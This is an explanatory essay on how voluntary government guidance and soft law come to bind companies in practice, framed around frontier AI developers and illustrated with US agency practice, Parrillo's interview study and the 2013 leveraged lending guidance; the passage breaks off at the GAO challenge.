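# How voluntary guidance becomes binding in practice for frontier AI developers

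## What guidance is and how it can come to bind

Governments steer companies both through law and through documents without legal force, such as guidelines, codes of practice, risk frameworks and signed pledges. Companies often treat these documents as if they were law. This matters for developers of advanced AI because much of what governments expect of them on testing, incident reporting and risk appears only in such documents.

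Suppose a company has just finished training a large model, and a government department has published voluntary guidance on how developers should test such models before release. The tests would take six weeks, and the company could skip them because no statute requires them. But its lawyers point out that the same department buys software from the company, that two competitors have publicly promised to run the tests, and that if the model later harms someone, a judge may ask why the company did not run them.

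### The main terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from US administrative law, illustrated here with examples from trucking. A legislative rule is a regulation that an agency makes under authority from Congress, normally after public notice and comment, and it has the force of law. A limit on how many hours a truck driver may spend at the wheel is one example. In an interpretive rule, the agency tells the public what it thinks an existing statute or regulation means, such as whether an hour in the queue at a loading dock counts towards the driver's limit. In a policy statement, the agency tells the public how it plans to use a discretionary power, such as by concentrating inspections on haulage firms with several past violations.

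Guidance is the umbrella term for interpretive rules and policy statements. The official US definition, reproduced in EPA's *Definitions of Guidance Documents*, covers general statements in which an agency sets policy on a legal or technical question or interprets a statute or regulation. A typical example is the aviation regulator's advice on how to apply to fly drones in an emergency. Elsewhere the word has much the same meaning: a public body's explanation, without the formal force of law, of how it interprets the law or plans to use its powers.

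Soft law is broader than guidance because private bodies can make it too. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Arizona State University law professor Gary Marchant defined it as a substantive commitment or obligation that government cannot directly enforce. Examples include the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and those Google wrote for its own staff.

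A code of practice is a set of detailed measures that companies may adopt to show they meet a broader legal duty. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the EU's AI Act imposes the duties and that developers may rely on the code to show they comply.

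The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gave a strict definition of "binding" in a 2017 recommendation. A text binds the public if failure to follow it can by itself be grounds for action against someone. By that test, guidance should never bind. Interpretive rules confuse the matter because they are full of words like "must", which ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2019) traces to the underlying law. If a driver goes over the limit, the agency punishes a breach of the regulation, not of the notice about loading docks. But a driver who disagrees with the notice still has to follow it or risk the penalty. ACUS concedes that people sometimes find they have no practical way to avoid following a text that leaves them legally free to ignore it. This practical sense of "binding" is the one that matters for a voluntary text.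 Hardening is the process by which such a text becomes disadvantageous or unlawful to ignore.

### Why governments use guidance, and why critics object

The most obvious reason agencies use guidance is speed. To issue a legislative rule, a US agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments, publish the final version and then wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) notes that guidance is exempt from the comment period, the wait and the requirements of several other statutes that slow rulemaking. An agency can also withdraw guidance more quickly than it can repeal a rule.

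Regulators may also not know enough yet to write a rule. Marchant told the Carnegie Council that at an off-the-record meeting on nanotechnology some fifteen years earlier, every federal agency present expected to rely on soft law in the short term. Regulations would need agreed definitions and measurement methods, which the agencies thought were ten years away. Soft law also lets people with technical knowledge do the drafting. Standards bodies used to deal with questions such as whether devices would plug into each other. With nanotechnology they began to write standards on risk management, and Marchant now describes them as something like quasi-regulators.

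Some public bodies use guidance because they have no stronger tool. US statutes leave many questions about new technology unassigned to any particular agency. A country where no leading developer is based cannot license or tax the companies whose models its citizens use. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, and found 101 instruments that bear on general-purpose AI. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

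Critics object that guidance is quick because it leaves out the steps that protect people. The public may get no chance to comment, the legislature does not vote, and courts often decline to review the text until an agency enforces it. ACUS points out that an agency can also promise to treat companies more leniently than a statute requires, which takes protection away from the people the statute was meant to serve. Those people rarely take part in the later proceedings where a company might contest the policy, so their only chance to comment is often while the agency is drafting it.

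Defenders reply, according to the Congressional Research Service, that research does not show agencies using guidance to avoid scrutiny, and that requiring more procedure would push agencies towards deciding case by case, with less transparency. ACUS opposed a general duty to invite written comments on policy statements because it feared that short-staffed agencies would leave documents in draft indefinitely, and that agencies which had taken comments would see guidance as a respectable substitute for legislative rules. Congress can overturn some guidance by a vote under the Congressional Review Act. Its audit office, GAO, concluded that the Act covers bank regulators' guidance on leveraged lending (loans to companies that already carry heavy debt), even though that guidance is a policy statement. Presidents George W. Bush and Donald Trump ordered extra review of guidance in 2007 and 2019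 respectively, but their successors revoked both orders.

The objections matter only to the extent that guidance constrains people in practice, because a document that everyone can ignore doesn't need a comment period.

### Six routes to binding force

A text without legal force can acquire practical force in at least six ways, and several may operate at once.

Voluntary guidance can become binding when a statute or regulation refers to it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes incorporation by reference, in which a law names one or more standards. If the law requires companies to meet a standard it names, that standard is no longer voluntary. Congress can also tell an agency to make its own guidance binding, as it did when it directed the US truck-safety regulator to move its guidance into regulations where practicable.

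Following voluntary guidance may be the easiest way to prove compliance with a binding duty. Faveri and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, a system that meets the official European standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, while a company that doesn't follow the standards has to show compliance in its own way. The EU's code of practice carries no such presumption, so it gives companies a similar but weaker incentive.

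An official who must approve or inspect a company may rely on non-binding guidance. Drawing on 135 interviews by the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) observes that a company has good reason to follow such guidance if it is inspected repeatedly and perfect compliance is practically impossible, because doing so builds a reputation for good faith. Officials also have reasons to follow the guidance. A departure for one company invites complaints of favouritism from others, and under the Office of Management and Budget's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007), federal staff should not depart from significant guidance without a justification and a supervisor's agreement.

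Officials may threaten other action, such as an enforcement case so expensive that the company would lose money even if it won, or a new law. Marchant's colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez gave the Carnegie Council the example of the American video-game industry, which created its own ratings board to avoid labelling rules from Congress.

A company's public promise to follow a voluntary programme may become enforceable. If the company does not follow the programme, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat the promise as a deceptive business practice. This applies even if the programme has no legal force, because the obligation comes from the company's own statement.

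Courts may use voluntary guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. When someone sues over an injury, the court asks what a careful company would have done, and it can readily use a published standard to answer that. Marchant expects that courts, at least in the United States, will sometimes enforce AI standards in this way. Insurers can apply the same pressure before anyone sues by refusing to cover a company that ignores the standard. According to Marchant, insurers had a huge effect on how companies handled nanomaterials while regulators were still working on definitions.

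These routes reach different companies. A statute that names a standard can reach every firm within its scope, including those that never chose to follow the standard. The promise route reaches only firms that have made promises, and a firm can avoid it by saying little in public or by promising something too vague to break. Inspection and approval matter a great deal in banking or medicines, where companies deal with the same officials for years, and much less in a field with no licensing authority.

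### How much AI soft law has an enforcement mechanism

Marchant and Gutierrez tried to measure how much AI soft law comes with any means of making people follow it. They ran a scoping review, which aims to map what exists in a field, and included programmes that fitted their definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI methods or applications, and had appeared by the end of 2019. They report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that they found 634 programmes, the earliest from 2001. Governments alone had created 36% of them, which surprised the researchers because many people take soft law to mean self-regulation by industry.

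They then coded each programme using 14 variables, such as its type and who created it, and 93 themes and sub-themes in the text, all picked by hand. Much of the material was general exhortation. *Soft law 2.0*, an article about the database on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that recommendations and strategies made up 54% of the programmes and statements of principle another 25%. Certification and similar voluntary schemes made up less than 3%.

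Only 31% of the programmes, or roughly 200, publicly disclosed any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure is generous because it counts staff training, a budget, or the appointment of an internal "champion" for the issue, as well as third-party verification. The share of programmes under which an outsider could detect a breach is presumably much smaller. The figure also omits some mechanisms, because the researchers could not count those that organisations had never published, and they worked mainly with English-language programmes, plus some that they machine-translated.

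A more basic limit is that the database records what is in the programmes themselves, while most of the six routes depend on something outside them, such as a statute passed later, an inspector's habits or a court. Even a list of principles with no mechanism can become evidence in a negligence case. The 31% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much AI soft law binds in practice. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their newer mapping, since reading legal texts cannot show whether the companies concerned treat a weak-looking obligation as binding.

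Before building the database, Marchant's project commissioned studies of particular soft law programmes in nanotechnology, the life sciences and information technology. The results were mixed. Programmes tended to fail when companies were better off ignoring them. Some companies ignored programmes they were publicly promising to follow, so endorsement is weak evidence of compliance.

### Four questions to ask of a voluntary text

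The same four questions apply to a banking circular and to an AI code, and the answers can be compared.

1. What legal force do the authors claim for the text? ACUS advises agencies to state prominently that a policy statement does not bind the public, and to keep mandatory language for duties that already exist in law. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, describes its guidance as its "current thinking" and tells companies that they may use another approach if it satisfies the law. A disclaimer of this sort is easy to write, so it settles only the first question.

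2. Where does the pressure to follow the text come from? The answer will be one or more of the six routes, or occasionally none of them.

3. What happens to a company that declines? It may hear nothing further, or it may face a longer review, a lawsuit or a lost contract. ACUS holds that people should have a fair opportunity to argue for a different lawful approach, but ACUS also warns that an internal appeal may cost too much to count as one. Agencies that publish their reasons when they accept an alternative make it easier for the next company to ask.

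4. How do the authors revise the text? Easy revision is the main argument for soft law in a field that moves as fast as AI. Ossification, the process by which a text becomes too slow or costly to revise, can take that advantage away, and some of the routes to binding force encourage it. Once a statute names a particular version of a standard, for instance, the standard's authors can publish a better one, but companies may have to go on following the old one until the legislature acts.

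## How US agency guidance binds in practice

American lawyers have argued for decades, mostly from court cases, about whether companies treat guidance as law. Court cases are a poor sample because only a tiny fraction of guidance reaches a judge, and judges mainly check a document for mandatory words such as "shall" without looking far into how officials use it. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo asked people who write, apply and receive guidance how it works. He concluded that companies often have no practical choice but to follow it, that the pressure to do so varies widely between fields, and that officials seldom intend to create that pressure.

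### Who Parrillo interviewed

Parrillo conducted his 135 interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, and most lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Career agency officials made up 26% of interviewees, people in industry 48%, and people from NGOs and unions 19%. He first asked the members and agency contacts of ACUS, which commissioned the study, to name people who knew guidance from experience. He then interviewed those people and asked them for more names. In most fields he stopped after one or two rounds of referrals, but he went to a third for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Experts on those two agencies made up almost half the total. The rest covered workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, banking and the federal health programmes outside the FDA.

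He used no fixed questionnaire, which suits a subject where a researcher doesn't yet know what to ask, but it means the study can't measure how common any practice is. Edward Rubin, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, accepted that limit but found it convincing when several people with decades of experience called a practice widespread.

The sample also leans towards government. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 had once worked in one, and about 69% of all interviewees were current or former officials. They may view officials' motives more kindly than a random sample of regulated companies would. The findings are most reliable where people with opposed interests agree. For example, drug-company lawyers and advocates at Public Citizen, which monitors and often criticises the FDA, both told Parrillo that the agency has most leverage over a company before it approves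 a product.

### Four pressures on companies

Companies are under the most pressure to follow guidance when they need an agency's approval in advance. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA agrees that it is safe and effective. In Parrillo's analysis, the incentive to follow guidance grows with the value of the approval, the company's uncertainty about what the agency will accept, the cost of applying again after a refusal, and the agency's freedom to delay. All four are high for new drugs. A company may ask to run its studies differently from the way the guidance suggests, but according to a former FDA official, the agency often replies that this will be "a review issue", meaning that it will decide after the company has paid for the studies, which can cost $100 million.

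How closely companies follow agency guidance depends heavily on the details of the approval scheme. Carmakers need a certificate from the EPA before they ship a new model, and a delay of a year or two can lose them the market to a competitor, so they do what the certifying office asks. Paper mills also need an EPA permit, which they must renew every five years. But if a mill applies on time, its old permit stays valid until the agency decides, so the mill loses nothing by waiting and argues with the agency much more freely. Pesticide makers run whatever studies the guidance recommends before registration. Afterwards they can turn down the EPA's requests with little risk, because the agency can cancel a registration only through a lengthy proceeding.

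Continuous monitoring gives companies a reason to follow guidance, because doing so builds a reputation for good faith with the agency that inspects them. Bank examinations, covered in the next section, are the clearest case, but Parrillo also cites statistical studies of pollution regulation. One found that companies that reported their own clean-air violations under an EPA policy later faced fewer inspections. Another found that companies with cleaner enforcement records got their permits faster.

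Goodwill that a company earns in one area can therefore help it in another, which gives an agency leverage even over matters where it has no approval power. The FDA used guidance to persuade makers of antibiotics to revise their claims that the drugs promote growth in farm animals. The companies did not need the agency's approval for that change, but they needed it for other products. They also expected a binding rule eventually.

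Interviewees disagreed about whether officials punish companies that resist. Several who knew the FDA well thought the fear was exaggerated, and one lawyer insisted that reviewers judge each application on its data alone. Daniel Troy, then general counsel of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, thought deliberate retaliation was rare but took unconscious retaliation seriously, because an official whom a company has overridden may be less forgiving next time. A company that fears retaliation will follow the guidance even if that fear is unfounded.

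The third pressure comes from inside the company. Drug and device makers have regulatory affairs departments, staffed mostly by scientists and engineers, whose job is to keep the FDA's confidence. Many other industries have compliance officers, whose numbers grew after federal sentencing guidelines encouraged compliance programmes in 1991. The distinction between guidance and a legislative rule matters little to either group. A bank's compliance officer wants to know what the bank has to do, and adds the contents of an agency bulletin to the list of requirements. The general counsel of one Fortune 500 company could not remember anyone asking whether the company could decline to follow a piece of guidance. Lawyers might have raised the question, but regulatory staff tend to keep them away from the agency. Richard Naples, chief regulatory officer of the device maker Becton Dickinson, had brought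 a lawyer to only a handful of FDA meetings in 25 years.

Small firms can acquire the same habits by hiring contractors. Doctors' practices, for example, often hire billing companies that know Medicare's guidance in detail and follow it. But Parrillo has less evidence on compliance staff than on approvals. Companies differ in how much authority they give these employees, and they publish little about it.

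The last pressure is fear of enforcement, which varies the most of the four. The expected cost of departing from guidance is roughly p × (C + q × S), where p is the chance that the agency notices and brings a case, C is the cost of the case whoever wins, q is the chance that the company loses, and S is the penalty if it does. Suppose a case would cost a company $2 million to fight, and it would have a 30% chance of losing and paying $20 million. If the agency is 50% likely to bring the case, departing from the guidance costs the company $4 million on average. If the chance is 1%, the average cost is $80,000, and many companies would take the risk.

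Bad publicity is a large part of C in some industries and almost none of it in others. When the alleged victims are a company's own customers or investors, the company loses much more in market value than it eventually pays in penalties, seven times as much in one study of accounting fraud. When the victims are third parties, as with most pollution, the loss roughly matches the penalties. Averages are also not useful when S is ruinous. The health department's inspector general excludes three to four thousand people and firms a year from programmes such as Medicare, and for a hospital exclusion usually means closure. A hospital facing exclusion can't risk a hearing, however good its legal argument. Very few interviewees mentioned the prospect that a court would defer to the agency's reading of the law, and only four gave it as a reason to follow guidance.

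### Where companies ignore guidance

If these four pressures explain compliance, guidance should have little effect where they are absent. Workplace safety is an approximate test of this. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves nothing in advance, and it has so few inspectors that interviewees put the average gap between visits to a workplace at 70 to 140 years. Fines are often $3,000 to $5,000, and full-time safety staff are rare outside the largest companies. John Newquist, who worked at OSHA for 29 years, said the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Others thought nobody knew the true level of compliance, and the largest companies did pay attention, so the evidence supports the explanation but isn't conclusive. By contrast, a separate agency inspects each mine four times a year, and mine operators know their inspectors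 and receive guidance from them constantly.

The Federal Trade Commission had a similar experience with firms that cheated people trying to settle their debts. David Vladeck, who ran its consumer protection bureau, recalled that the agency brought about 25 lawsuits and had to prove anew in each that the conduct was illegal. Many other firms carried on because they were unlikely to be caught. The agency could sue quickly enough to drive them out only once a legislative rule defined the illegal conduct.

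Water pollution law shows how the same guidance can have different force in different settings. Federal law forbids discharges into "waters of the United States" without a permit, and for years guidance was the main explanation of which streams and wetlands that phrase covers. Some landowners ask the Army Corps of Engineers whether their land is covered. According to a lawyer at an environmental group, guidance worked about as well as a legislative rule for these landowners, because they had come to the agency and needed its answer. Other landowners build without asking. To stop them, the EPA has to find them and prove its case in court, where guidance has at most persuasive weight, so the lack of a rule made a real difference. We can therefore learn little about a document's force from its wording until we know whether the regulated party needs something from the agency or the agency has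 to take that party to court.

### Why officials stop making exceptions

An agency could relieve this pressure by readily granting exceptions, but often it doesn't, partly because companies themselves demand consistency. When the EPA asks a company to install equipment as part of a settlement, the company wants to know whether its competitors will have to do the same. Companies that have already complied have a further reason to object, since an exception would spare their rivals the money they spent, and they can end up defending guidance they once disliked. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer who later advised drug companies, heard far more complaints that reviewers were departing from guidance than that they were following it too closely.

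Members of Congress, journalists and campaign groups watch for favours to industry, and treating everyone the same protects officials from accusations of favouritism. Officials also fear that granting one exception will prompt many similar requests. A former division director in the Medicare programme said that word of an exception always got out.

Officials also have little time to assess alternatives to the guidance. They have to check the company's evidence, since they can't simply trust a party that wants a concession. The Corps of Engineers makes around 45,000 decisions a year about which land the water law covers, and its field staff use a checklist. The FDA's generic drugs office handles roughly ten times as many applications as its new drugs office, and a former agency lawyer thought this was one reason the generics office was less flexible. Getting a superior's approval adds delay.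 Superiors have even less time and less technical knowledge than their staff, and they don't like to overrule people they need to keep. Because companies know this, they seldom appeal.

Parrillo prefers what he calls principled flexibility, in which the agency grants an exception, publishes its reasons and applies the same reasoning to later cases. Competitors can then claim the exception too, and outsiders can see that it wasn't a favour. The aviation regulator does something similar with new technology. It negotiates individual exceptions in confidence, then publishes a general policy once the technology matures, without revealing any company's secrets. But writing out reasons takes staff time, which most agencies lack.

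Some officials refuse exceptions because they believe the guidance is right. Parrillo considers this the least defensible reason, because an agency that wants to close off debate about a policy should make a legislative rule. Interviewees mentioned it less often than the other reasons. One former agency general counsel described career staff who tried to commit their superiors to guidance by getting them to sign it.

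### Do agencies mean to bind?

Robert Anthony, a law professor, wrote the 1992 article on guidance that legal scholars still cite more than any other. He argued that agencies often issue guidance with the intent or effect of binding the public, while formally reserving discretion in order to satisfy the courts. He thought such guidance should go through public notice and comment. In the recommendation that followed his work, ACUS kept only the intent part of the test and told agencies not to issue policy statements "intended to impose binding substantive standards".

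Parrillo agrees with Anthony that companies often have no real choice, but rejects his emphasis on agencies' intent. A drug company follows FDA guidance because Congress required approval for drugs, whatever the official who wrote the guidance intended. Most senior officials presumably know that companies will comply. If that knowledge counted as an intent to bind, many agencies could hardly issue guidance at all.

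This explains persuasively where the pressure comes from. It is less persuasive about the choice that worries Anthony's followers, in which an official who could make a rule issues guidance instead because it takes less work and companies will obey it anyway. In 2006, for example, the FDA issued a legislative rule on the information that drug labels must contain, then quickly followed it with about twenty guidance documents. Klasmeier said many people saw these as a way for career staff to get round the version of the rule that the White House had approved. Parrillo replies that such cases raise a different question, which is what policies are important enough to need full procedure, and that courts long ago gave up on answering it.

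In *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010), Connor Raso assembled larger-scale data on agencies' use of guidance and concluded that they do not frequently use it to avoid rulemaking. This is compatible with Parrillo's result, because an agency may issue guidance for ordinary reasons, such as answering a question that fifty companies have asked, and all fifty may then treat the answer as law. Guidance is also hard to count because nobody keeps a complete collection. Estimates of its length range from twenty to two hundred times that of the regulations.

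### Two kinds of ossification

Ossification, in its original sense, happens to legislative rules. In a 1992 article on "deossifying" rulemaking, Thomas McGarity blamed the accumulated demands of courts, presidents and Congress for more analysis and fuller justification. He argued that as rules became slower and riskier to make, agencies turned to less formal tools, including guidance.

Two studies by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee provide evidence against the idea that rulemaking has stalled everywhere. In 2010, they found that procedural requirements did not generally stop federal agencies from acting, or from acting in reasonable time. In a 2012 study of the Interior Department's regulations from 1950 to 1990, they found that the department kept issuing many rules, and fairly quickly. These results are weaker evidence about the rules that matter most here, because averages include many routine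 rules, and no dataset can include rules that an agency never began because it expected them to take too long.

In *Shining Light on the Federal Regulatory Process*, his testimony to a US House committee, Parrillo (2018) shared the worry that heavier procedure pushes agencies towards case-by-case decisions, in which companies learn the policy only when they are refused or sued. A drug-company executive told him that legislative rules were better in the abstract, but that knowing the FDA's thinking now was better than waiting twenty years.

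Guidance can also be binding in the sense that an agency can no longer easily change it, as happened with the water-pollution guidance. The Obama administration published a draft to replace the George W. Bush administration's version, but the Corps's field staff kept using a checklist based on the old one. They had so many decisions to make that they needed a form, and any landowner with a stake in a decision could have noticed if they departed from it. The administration eventually withdrew the draft and made a legislative rule, which a court then blocked.

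Extra procedure can make guidance even harder to change, and the FDA has more of it than most agencies. Under its good guidance practices, which grew partly out of an industry petition in the 1990s, the FDA normally publishes important guidance (Level 1) as a draft and takes comments before issuing the final version. It takes comments on Level 2 documents, which describe existing practice or make minor changes, only once they are in use (Federal Register, 2024). Any substantial change of policy therefore has to go through the slower Level 1 process again.

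Some drafts then stay drafts for years. In 2013 the FDA withdrew a batch that it had issued before 2010 and never completed. Each draft carries a notice that it is not for implementation, but a trade association official told Parrillo that companies that need product approval follow drafts almost without exception, because a draft is the best available evidence of what reviewers want. The agency therefore gets most of the benefit of a final document as soon as it publishes the draft, and has less reason to spend scarce staff time answering the comments. An official in the FDA's policy office said that industry's main complaint was confusion over drafts rather than rigidity.

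In 2011, FDA recommended ways to shorten the gap between draft and final guidance. A later statute required it to identify best practices again, and its *Draft Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance*, published in December 2023, covered how it develops, reviews and clears these documents. One idea was to issue more Level 1 guidance without taking comments first. In *FDA wants to issue guidance docs without public comment* (2024), APC, a trade group for pharmacies that mix their own medicines, called this one of the agency's more worrisome proposals. The objection has some force, because if companies follow guidance from the first day, later comments come too late for those that have already spent money on complying.

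### Remedies and presidential orders

In December 2017, ACUS replaced its 1992 advice with a recommendation based on Parrillo's study. Most of its proposals address a particular cause of rigidity. Because agencies are expected to be consistent, an agency that accepts an alternative approach should publish its decision and reasons if others could use them. Because superiors tend to back their own staff, appeals should go to a senior official who does not directly supervise the person who refused. Requests for exceptions should go to offices used to working with companies, such as those that write rules, rather than to enforcement staff. Front-line staff should receive training and an assurance that a properly approved exception won't harm their careers. Companies afraid to complain should be able to do so through a trade association or an ombudsman.

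None of this changes the pressures on companies, which come from statutes. It also costs money, so Parrillo advises agencies to focus on the guidance that companies are least able to ignore.

Presidents have preferred general limits on agency guidance. In October 2019, Donald Trump signed two executive orders. One told agencies to put all their guidance in a searchable online database, let the public petition for its withdrawal, and submit significant documents to at least 30 days of public comment and a White House review. The other barred agencies from treating a failure to follow guidance as a violation in itself. Joe Biden revoked both on his first day in office in January 2021.

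When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the order Biden had used to rescind the 2019 orders, but that did not by itself reinstate them. Eleven days later he told agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and defined "regulation" to include guidance documents. That gives agencies a reason to withdraw old guidance and makes new guidance harder to issue.

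Justice Department lawyers bring many of the government's enforcement cases. Memos in 2017 and 2018 restricted their use of guidance, and a 2021 memo replaced that policy. The Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025) withdrew the 2021 memo that February and ordered a report within 30 days on how to eliminate improper guidance. Burba and Mathur (2025), in *DOJ's Shifting View of Guidance Documents*, read it as reviving the substance of the two earlier memos. The 2025 memo binds only the department's own staff and, according to a footnote, nobody can enforce it against the government.

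Such limits can help a company that is in court or close to it, but they do much less for one that is waiting for a permit or expects the same inspector next year. In Parrillo's interviews, companies of the second kind had the least freedom to ignore guidance.

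## US bank guidance on leveraged lending

In 2013 the three main US bank regulators published guidance on leveraged lending. Many banks changed their lending little until the regulators put pressure on them in 2014. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later studied the change in lending. Their results show which companies responded to guidance, and when, more precisely than Parrillo's interviews could.

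### Leveraged loans and the six-times marker

Leveraged loans go to heavily indebted companies. They often pay for the borrower to buy a competitor or for an investment firm to buy the borrower. One bank typically arranges the loan and sells much of it to other lenders and investment funds. Because the bank earns a fee and may keep little of the risk, it has less reason to turn away a weak borrower. Regulators worried that this would spread badly made loans through the financial system. They had also seen banks stuck with large volumes of risky loans when investors stopped buying.

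Three US regulators issued the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* in 2013, replacing a version from 2001: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks; and the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks. The guidance mainly measured debt against EBITDA, a company's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, which roughly indicates the cash a business generates. Lenders commonly call a loan leveraged if the borrower's total debt exceeds four times EBITDA. The agencies wrote that debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries", and that supervisors commonly accept a borrower's ability to repay as adequate if the borrower can pay off all its senior secured debt, or at least half its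 total debt, within five to seven years.

Suppose a company has EBITDA of $100 million a year and spends $15 million of it on taxes and equipment. If it owes $550 million at 8% interest, its debt is 5.5 times EBITDA. It pays $44 million a year in interest, which leaves $41 million to pay down the debt. Ignoring the interest it saves as the debt shrinks, the company can repay $287 million in seven years, slightly more than half. If it borrows $650 million instead, its debt is 6.5 times EBITDA. It then pays $52 million a year in interest and can repay only $231 million in seven years, or about 36%, so the larger loan fails both tests.

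Bankers could dispute these figures. For example, adding $20 million of expected merger savings to the second borrower's EBITDA would lower its ratio to 5.4. Examiners later criticised adjustments of this kind that lacked reasonable support. They also counted any further debt that the loan agreement allowed, so a borrower with a $550 million loan and permission to borrow another $100 million had a ratio of 6.5.

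The agencies said they were not adopting the guidance as a rule. Yet they gave it a "compliance date" two months after publication, described its contents as "minimum expectations", and estimated that 75 institutions would spend about 86,000 hours building the systems it called for. They also warned that poor risk management could contribute to a finding of "unsafe-and-unsound" banking, which federal law allows them to punish. The agencies received 16 comment letters on the draft, and some commenters objected that the repayment test looked like a fixed limit. In response, the agencies moved the test out of the underwriting standards and presented it as an example of how supervisors rate loans.

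### How examiners gave the guidance force

Publication alone did not keep lending below the marker. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Hogan Lovells discusses U.S. Regulators Continued Focus on Leveraged Lending* (2015) reports Treasury Department research on the share of new large corporate loans that went to borrowers with debt above six times EBITDA. That share rose from about 15% before the guidance to 33% about a year later. Investors were eager for high-yielding loans at the time, so it might have risen further without the guidance. But examiners also found that banks were not following the guidance. In their 2013 review of large loans, they criticised 42% of the $429 billion of leveraged loans they sampled, according to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Resist Standards for Junk Loans* (2014).

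Bank examiners can press a company in ways that most regulators cannot. At the largest banks, they work on the premises all year and can read confidential files. Under the Shared National Credit programme, the three agencies jointly review big loans shared by several lenders. Examiners rate each loan they review as pass, special mention, substandard, doubtful or loss, and they "criticise" every loan below a pass. If they find a wider problem, they can send the bank a letter listing "matters requiring attention" or, when they want faster action, "matters requiring immediate attention". The letter is not a penalty, but a bank that ignores one risks a formal order and a poor overall rating, which can lead regulators to refuse it permission to merge or expand.

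Regulators began writing to individual banks about leveraged loans in September 2013. They started monthly monitoring in 2014 and found that several loans were riskier than the banks had recorded, according to *Wall Street faces toughest regulatory challenge yet on new loan review*. That year the Federal Reserve sent Credit Suisse a letter demanding that it immediately fix problems with its adherence to the guidance. Press reports disagree on whether the letter went out in July or September. The lack of response to the guidance had surprised some regulators, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

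The letter affected other banks once the press reported it. Bankers told the trade publication Buyouts that every bank in the US leveraged loan market was holding back on highly leveraged deals, and one said that banks "will not go up against the regulators". The loan industry's trade association, the LSTA, later said similarly that "publicized punishments" in 2014 persuaded bankers to conform more strictly. Lenders have an interest in portraying the guidance as coercive, but they also decided which loans to make.

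On 7 November 2014 the agencies answered 26 questions about the guidance in *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing March 2013 Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. They denied that six times EBITDA was a "bright line" and wrote that a loan could fail the repayment test and still receive a pass rating overall. But they also confirmed that they had criticised banks for making new leveraged loans that did not deserve a pass rating, and that the same expectations applied whether a bank meant to keep a loan or sell it. An examiner who rated a new loan below pass could therefore also conclude that the bank should never have made it. A bank had to predict that rating before lending, and the two numerical tests were among its best clues.

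At the same time, the agencies published the results of that year's review, which covered 782 leveraged borrowers with $623 billion of loan commitments. In *Shared National Credits Program 2014 Leveraged Loan Supplement* (2014), they reported that examiners had criticised 54% of the loans made since June 2013 to borrowers with debt above six times EBITDA. Six times EBITDA was therefore not an absolute limit, but loans above it were more likely than not to be criticised.

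Examiners found many departures from the guidance at every large bank that arranged leveraged loans. The agencies promised more frequent reviews and wrote that banks unable or unwilling to manage the risks should stop leveraged lending until they improved. After receiving comments on the draft guidance, the agencies had presented the repayment test as only an example, but they now called it a "minimum" expectation.

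### Which lenders changed

Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, examined how leveraged lending changed at large, closely supervised banks, at other banks and at nonbanks (lenders, such as investment firms, that take no deposits and have no bank examiners). They found that the guidance mainly affected the large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors issued important clarifications.

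The difference in how large and small banks responded is the best evidence that supervision mattered more than the text of the guidance. The same guidance applied to all federally regulated lenders, and the agencies had confirmed in the FAQ that it wasn't limited to the largest underwriters. If publication had been enough, smaller banks should have responded too. The comparison isn't perfect, because the largest institutions held most of these loans and so had more lending to change.

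The Credit Suisse letter, the FAQ and the tougher review came within a few months of each other, so the dates alone cannot show which of them changed banks' behaviour. The FAQ had no more legal force than the guidance it explained, but it may have worked because banks learned from it how examiners were already treating individual loans.

Kim and colleagues also found that leveraged lending moved from banks to nonbanks. They found no evidence that nonbanks had laxer lending policies, but nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing business. Instead of lending $650 million to the company in the earlier example, a bank might lend $400 million to a fund that makes the whole loan. The fund's investors would take the first losses, so the bank would be safer than if it had lent to the company directly, but it would still lose money if the loan went badly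 enough. The agencies had anticipated part of this problem and told banks to measure and report how much they had lent to certain funds that held leveraged loans.

The agencies wanted to limit risk both in banks and in the wider financial system. The shift to nonbanks suggests they made more progress on the first aim than the second. Their examiners could discourage a bank from making a loan, but had no such influence over a fund willing to make it instead.

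### The challenge in Congress and the withdrawal

The agencies had never sent the guidance to Congress, because they did not consider it a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Senator Pat Toomey asked GAO to decide whether it was one. In letters to GAO in July 2017, the agencies argued that the guidance set no legally binding standards, was neither certain nor final, and did not substantially affect anyone's rights or obligations.

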